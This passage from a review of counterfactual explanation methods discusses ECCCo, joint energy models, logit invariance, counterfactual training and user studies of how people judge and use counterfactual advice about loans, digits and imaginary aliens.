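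*Do Joint Energy-Based Models Produce More Plausible Counterfactual Explanations?* (Pezzali, 2024) tests the connection more directly, using ECCCo without the conformal penalty. Pezzali trained ten joint energy models for each of eight combinations of data and network design, and compared each model's generative loss, which is lower when the model generates data better, with the implausibility of its counterfactuals. If the claim were right, the two should have a clearly positive correlation, but the correlations ranged from −0.63 to 0.51. With only ten models per combination, chance could produce values like these.

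He also compared joint energy models with ordinary networks of the same design. Valid counterfactuals for the joint energy models were clearly more plausible in two of the eight combinations, clearly less plausible in two and not clearly different in the other four.

These results don't refute the claim, because many of the models were poor. One joint energy model classified only 22% of handwritten digits correctly, so it had hardly learned the data. Pezzali didn't tune the penalties or stabilise the training, which is notoriously difficult for such models. The test also isn't independent, since it comes from a bachelor's thesis that two of ECCCo's designers supervised.

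The measure of faithfulness also favours ECCCo, because the samples come from the classifier's energy, which ECCCo minimises. In his doctoral dissertation, *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, Altmeyer (2026) concedes that the method is biased towards this measure by construction, and adds that the same is true of other methods designed around a particular measure, such as low cost. That is fair, but few people would dispute that cost matters to an applicant, whereas it is unclear whether energy reveals what a classifier has learned.

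### Whether the logits describe a distribution at all

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out a problem with reading logits this way. Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, because $e^{g(x)}$ cancels from the numerator and denominator. But it multiplies the implied density of $x$ by $e^{g(x)}$, so that density can become almost anything.

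Suppose the classifier in the income example has a logit of $4(x_1-0.5)$ for approval, where $x_1$ is income, and 0 for refusal. These logits give the approval probabilities used above, 50% at an income of 0.5 and 95% at 1.25. The energy for approval keeps falling as income rises, so the implied density grows without limit and can't be scaled to a total of 1. These logits therefore don't define a distribution. ECCCo would keep raising the applicant's income until its distance penalty stopped it. Altmeyer and colleagues noticed that ECCCo sometimes overshoots.

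Now add this function to both logits, where $x_2$ is spending:

$$g(x)=-\tfrac12(x_1+3)^2-\tfrac12(x_2-b)^2$$

The implied distribution of approved applicants is now a bell curve centred on $(1, b)$. The centre is close to the average approved applicant if $b$ is 1, but at a level of spending that nobody has if $b$ is −10. The two versions give every possible applicant the same decision with the same probability, yet a search with a large energy weight would send applicants to very different places. Schut and colleagues' method would be unaffected because it uses only the probabilities.

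Somebody could exploit this deliberately. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) alters an image classifier so that its logits change but its probabilities don't. Heatmaps based on the logits then highlight the upper left corner of a picture instead of the football they should locate, while heatmaps based on the probabilities stay the same. The demonstration doesn't involve counterfactuals, but an energy term depends on the same logits. An auditor could detect the tax trick described earlier by testing unrealistic inputs, because it changed the classifier's outputs off the manifold. That test would miss this change, which leaves the output probabilities the same for every input.

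Ordinary training isn't designed to produce a misleading $g$, and the resulting logits may still contain useful information about the data. Srinivas and Fleuret suspect they do, because explanations based on logits are often surprisingly sensible. They trained an image classifier with an extra term that pulled its implied distribution towards that of the real data, and its explanations improved. When they pushed the two distributions apart, the explanations got worse. The extra term reduced accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2% in their main experiment, although the drop was smaller in other settings.

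For joint energy models, the objection has much less force. They learn to give real inputs a high density as well as the right label:

$$\log p_\theta(x,y)=\log p_\theta(y\mid x)+\log p_\theta(x)$$

Adding $g$ changes only the second term, so training penalises any $g$ that shifts density away from the data. Grathwohl and colleagues report that this training also improves classifiers' calibration and robustness.

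For an ordinary network, ECCCo describes a property of the network's internal numbers that may be unrelated to its decisions, so an applicant has no reason to care about it. ECCCo is also unavailable for many lenders' models, and Altmeyer and colleagues did not apply it to classifiers without gradients, such as decision trees.

### Changing the classifier instead of the search

If plausible counterfactuals depend on what the classifier has learned, a lender can try to teach it better. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, generate counterfactuals while the network is still training and use them to correct it. Each round works as follows:

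1. The program picks some training cases, gives each a random target class and searches for a counterfactual by following the gradient.
2. If the search reaches the target class, the program compares the result with a real case of that class. Training lowers the energy of the real case and raises the energy of the counterfactual.
3. The program also keeps an early step of each search, when no feature has changed much. Training teaches the network to give this slightly altered input its original label, as in ordinary training against adversarial examples.

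The second step uses the difference in energy

$$\mathcal E_\theta(x^+,y^+)-\mathcal E_\theta(x',y^+)$$

where $x^+$ is the real case and $x'$ the counterfactual. As the counterfactuals become more realistic, the two effects increasingly cancel out. For features that people can't change, such as age, the program copies the counterfactual's value into the real case before comparing them. The network then has to become realistic through the other features, which should make it rely less on age.

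They compared networks trained in this way with ordinary ones on nine datasets, usually generating the counterfactuals with ECCCo. These are the results for the five real datasets:

| Data | Reduction in average distance to real cases | Reduction in cost with protected features | Valid counterfactuals, ordinary → new training |
|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 11% | 44% | 100% → 100% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11% | 66% | 100% → 94% |
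| Credit card default | 10% | −18% | 100% → 72% |
| Census | 0% | 4% | 99% → 68% |
| Handwritten digits | 6% | −35% | 100% → 100% |

(Negative numbers are increases. The two census reductions are not statistically significant, and the last column is for searches that could change every feature.)

The paper's headline figure, a reduction in implausibility of up to 90%, comes from an artificial dataset of concentric circles and uses a different measure, which compares all the counterfactuals with all the real cases at once. On that measure, implausibility fell by 25% to 63% on the four real tables and did not change significantly on the digits.

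The comparison probably makes the method look better than it is. The distances cover only valid counterfactuals, and on the credit card data more than a quarter of the searches failed after the new training, so the remaining cases may be the easier ones. The baseline plausibility is also low, because ECCCo's counterfactuals for ordinary networks can be much less plausible than those of the Wachter search, as in the California results above.

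The training made the networks much harder to fool with small changes to their inputs, usually without reducing their accuracy on normal data. The exception was Give Me Some Credit, where accuracy fell substantially. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that the ordinary network's accuracy there depended on meaningless associations. With age protected, the measured sensitivity to age fell from 0.20 to zero on the credit card data but rose from 0.16 to 0.71 on Give Me Some Credit.

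Using REVISE as the source of counterfactuals during training usually produced smaller improvements than using ECCCo, and more often made plausibility worse. This is some evidence that faithful counterfactuals help diagnose and correct a network, even if they would be of little use to an applicant.

Counterfactual training can't explain a decision that a model has already made, because it produces a different model. It can also change who gets a loan. In the income example, the program would treat (0.5, −1) as a mistake and raise that point's energy for approval. If it raised the energy far enough, the classifier would start rejecting well-paid people who spend very little. The training data contain so few of them that overall accuracy would hardly change, and the lender might not notice.

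## What experiments with people show

Both sides of the dispute make assumptions about people, for example that an applicant will follow unrealistic advice or mistake an unnecessary change for a reason. Only a few experiments bear on these assumptions, and most measure learning or opinions rather than decisions in people's own lives.

### Learning to feed aliens

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, tested whether realistic counterfactuals help people learn how a model behaves. They knew of no earlier study that had done so. Participants played a game in which they chose how many leaves of five different plants to feed a pack of imaginary aliens. A good mix made the pack grow and a bad one made it shrink, but nobody told the players which plants mattered.

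The game lasted 12 rounds. After every second round, players saw their last two choices and mixes that would have worked better. Half the players received closest counterfactuals, and the other half received what the researchers call computationally plausible ones, which had to be cases from the model's training data.

The closest group improved more as the game went on. If the type of counterfactual made no difference, a gap in progress at least this large would occur only 1.7% of the time (p = 0.017). The researchers had expected the second kind to help more, because it would show players what the data looked like. Two of them, Artelt and Hammer, had designed the density constraints described earlier, so they had no obvious reason to hope for the opposite.

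The gap between the groups appeared late in the game, with effect sizes of 0.69 and 1.10 in the last two rounds. An effect size of 1 means that the groups' averages differ by one standard deviation. Over the whole game, the groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.112).

Although the closest group fed the aliens better, both groups rated the counterfactuals about equally useful. The closest group was also no better at identifying which plants were relevant. Its players judged 2.85 of the five plants correctly on average, compared with 3.21 in the plausible group and 2.5 expected from guessing. Only the plausible group did significantly better than guessing, but the two groups did not differ significantly from each other.

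This makes the result harder to explain. In the game, growth depended on plant 2, but only if the mix also had one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four of plant 5. If a player fed the aliens plenty of plant 2 but none of plants 4 and 5, the closest counterfactual could add just one leaf of plant 4. If that mix was missing from the training data, the plausible counterfactual might also change plants 1 and 3, which had no effect. A single change should make it easier to see what matters, but then the closest group should have named the relevant plants more accurately. Kuhl and colleagues suggest two other causes: larger changes may take more effort to process, and narrowly missing a good result may motivate people to try harder.

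The study was also small. The researchers recruited 100 people online and excluded 26 who rushed, failed attention checks or kept giving the same answers. That left 40 in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group. The researchers call for larger studies to confirm the result.

A bigger problem is that the game had no data manifold to leave. The researchers began with every possible mix of plants, all equally common, and trained the model on a sample that left out at least two-thirds of them. A mix outside the training data was therefore as typical as one inside it, so limiting "plausible" counterfactuals to the training data made them more distant without making them more typical. The model also stayed the same throughout, and players could change any plant freely, conditions that most favour closest counterfactuals. The experiment is decent evidence that larger changes make learning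 harder, but it could not have detected a benefit from realism.

### What people find plausible

Psychologists use "plausible" to describe how believable a counterfactual seems to people. According to the accounts Kuhl and colleagues describe, a counterfactual may be believable because it is easy to imagine, similar to what happened, likely, or consistent with what the person already knows.

They cite experiments by Felipe De Brigard and others that support the second account. The more similar people thought a counterfactual was to what had happened, the more plausible they judged it. Players in the closest group may therefore have found their counterfactuals more plausible than the other group did, although the survey after the game didn't measure this.

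In the income example, similarity favours the closest counterfactual, (0.5, −1), because the applicant's spending stays the same. It is less certain whether this counterfactual is consistent with prior knowledge. A debt adviser who has seen hundreds of household budgets might find it odd that somebody on that income spends so little, while a thrifty applicant might find it normal.

Delaney and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, say that psychologists more often treat plausibility as consistency with prior knowledge than as similarity. Their own experiment used things everyone knows well.

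### Correcting misread images

Delaney and colleagues asked people to make counterfactuals rather than judge them. They gave 42 computer science students a simple drawing tool and 50 handwritten digits that a neural network had misclassified. For example, a student might add or erase pixels in a 5 that the network had labelled a 3, to help the network label it correctly. The researchers asked half the students to make the smallest changes they could. Five other students edited 30 misclassified doodles of things such as helicopters and pizzas.

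The researchers then ran four methods on the same images: the Wachter search, the contrastive explanation method, the prototype method and REVISE. They averaged the students' versions of each image and compared the average with each method's version.

On the digits, the students made larger changes than every method except REVISE. Those who had to keep their changes small changed less than the others, but still edited less sparingly than the methods designed for it. Students also tended to add whole parts, such as rotor blades when the network had misclassified a helicopter as a mushroom.

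To test whether such edits made the images more typical, the researchers selected prototypes of each class. They then checked whether training the network on an edited image would adjust its weights in the same direction as training it on a prototype. By this measure, the students' images were more like the prototypes than any method's were, including those of the method that steers towards prototypes. The other measures, shown here for the digits, are less uniform:

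| Source of the counterfactual | Network's average confidence | IM1 (lower is better) | Outlier score (higher is better) | Value as training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter search | 0.62 | 1.01 | 0.04 | 43% |
| Contrastive explanation method | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 43% |
| Prototype method | 0.66 | 1.01 | 0.08 | 49% |
| REVISE | 0.33 | 1.04 | 0.32 | 46% |
| Students | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 50% |

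(The last column shows how accurately a simple classifier recognises real digits after learning only from the 50 counterfactuals, as a percentage of its accuracy after learning from 50 prototypes.)

The students' counterfactuals lead most clearly on the network's confidence. REVISE and the prototype method have better outlier scores than the students. The differences in IM1 are tiny, and that measure also has weaknesses.

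The task explains part of the result. Every image already belonged to the class that the students were moving it towards, so helping the program meant drawing a clearer 5. By contrast, a refused loan applicant isn't necessarily a good borrower who was misclassified. The students also apparently couldn't check when the network's answer would change, so it made sense to change more than the minimum.

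Averaging many drawings probably also made the results look more typical, because individual quirks cancel out. But it can't explain the larger changes, since an average image is never further from the original than the separate drawings are on average.

Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer explanations that rely on prototypes. Their experiment shows what students drew, but they didn't ask the students which explanations they would prefer to receive.

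### Why the two results need not conflict

Kuhl and colleagues measured what players learned about an unfamiliar world of aliens, while Delaney and colleagues recorded what students produced when working with familiar digits. A typical example helps only people who can recognise it as typical. The students had known what a 5 looks like since childhood, but the players had no idea what aliens normally eat.

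The experiments also differ in what counts as a small change. Editing a helicopter's rotor blades changes many pixels but only one feature of the helicopter. Delaney and colleagues suggest that people look for minimal differences in meaning rather than in pixels. If so, the students' large edits are compatible with De Brigard's finding about similarity.

A loan application differs from the tasks in both experiments. Applicants already understand its features, such as income and debt, so a small change in the data is usually a small change in meaning too. They know their own finances well but little about the model or the lender's other customers. Neither experiment therefore shows which kind of counterfactual a lender should send.

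### Loans and other familiar decisions

Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, compared realistic and unrealistic counterfactuals for more familiar decisions. They showed online workers pairs of counterfactuals and asked which was more satisfying. The counterfactuals came from DiCE, which makes small changes; FACE, which returns real cases; and the researchers' own compromise between the two. The researchers expected people to like FACE best and DiCE least.

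In 430 comparisons about credit and 573 about predicting high incomes, people had no significant preference for any method. In 481 comparisons about lung cancer, which used artificial data, they preferred DiCE to FACE (p = 0.014). That isn't strong evidence, because the study tested three pairs of methods in each of three settings, and the chance that at least one of nine tests gives a p-value below 0.05 by luck is roughly one in three.

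In the credit comparisons, workers gave more detail as their reason for 28 choices and fewer changes as their reason for only two. Many seem to have taken a long list of changes for a thorough explanation. This supports the critics' worry about unnecessary changes, since people could find a counterfactual that also raises the applicant's spending more satisfying than one that changes only income.

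Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, asked 20 online workers to imagine that a lender had refused them a loan and to choose between two ways of getting it. The workers chose the option with the smaller total change 63.81% of the time, against 50% by chance. Their reasons varied a lot. One worker preferred moving from a private-sector job to a government one over asking for a smaller loan. Others picked an option only because the alternative required an impossibly large change.

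In a second study, with about 40 people, Choudhury and colleagues modelled each person as first rejecting any option that changes a feature by more than they would accept, then picking the remaining option that is easiest by their own standards. With limits and weights fitted to each person, the model predicted 84.37% of choices. This suggests that people care about what they personally could do, which neither closeness nor density measures. But the applicants were artificial, and the researchers generated each of their features independently, so the study provides no evidence about unusual combinations such as (0.5, −1).

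Choudhury and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Tominaga and others that is less favourable to closest counterfactuals. Participants gave low ratings to counterfactuals with few, small changes and described them as unrealistic or undesirable.

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, by Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), examined whether the usual scores for counterfactuals predict how people rate them. The researchers asked 167 people to rate counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Across all 85 counterfactuals, the distance to the nearest training cases barely correlated with the ratings (below 0.1 in either direction). The only significant correlation, 0.307, was with a score for whether a counterfactual lies nearer to real cases of its new class than to those of other classes.

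Even that correlation is hard to interpret. The rating scale ran from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), and Liedeker and colleagues don't mention reversing it. If they didn't, people liked the higher-scoring counterfactuals less. All the counterfactuals also came from the prototype method, so they may have varied too little in realism to show its effect.

When asked directly whether a counterfactual is plausible, people who dislike the explanation may call it implausible even if it resembles real cases. Liedeker and colleagues asked about accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction, and a single underlying score accounted for 74% of the variation in the answers. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), which collected ratings of 30 counterfactuals from 206 people, likewise concludes that people probably judge an explanation as a whole.

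This also limits what researchers can learn from *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025), which uses those ratings. If satisfied people give high marks for everything, a high mark for feasibility will predict satisfaction even when feasibility isn't the cause.

### Whether anyone gets a better outcome

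None of these studies tests whether a realistic counterfactual helps people get a loan, a job or any other favourable real-world decision. The alien game comes closest, because its players achieved better results, but they could change their choices instantly, without effort or expense.

De Toni and colleagues wrote in 2022 that research on recourse still lacked evaluations with real users. They explained that such a test needs people who feel a machine has treated them unfairly in a decision about their own lives, which is hard to recreate in an experiment. A participant choosing between two imaginary loan applications, for example, doesn't have to find the extra income or live with the debt.

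Delaney and colleagues describe an experiment in which van der Waa and others gave people explanations from a simulated app for managing diabetes. Counterfactuals did not improve the participants' knowledge, but people followed the app's advice even when it was wrong. People might also follow bad advice from a lender if it came as a believable counterfactual.

A lender could settle much of the question by running a trial in which it randomly sends refused applicants either the closest counterfactual or a realistic one, then records who reapplies, who is approved and who repays. Historical records like those Asemota and Hooker used can show which changes people make, but not whether an explanation led to them. The trial would have to last long enough for people to change their finances and for the lender to update its model.
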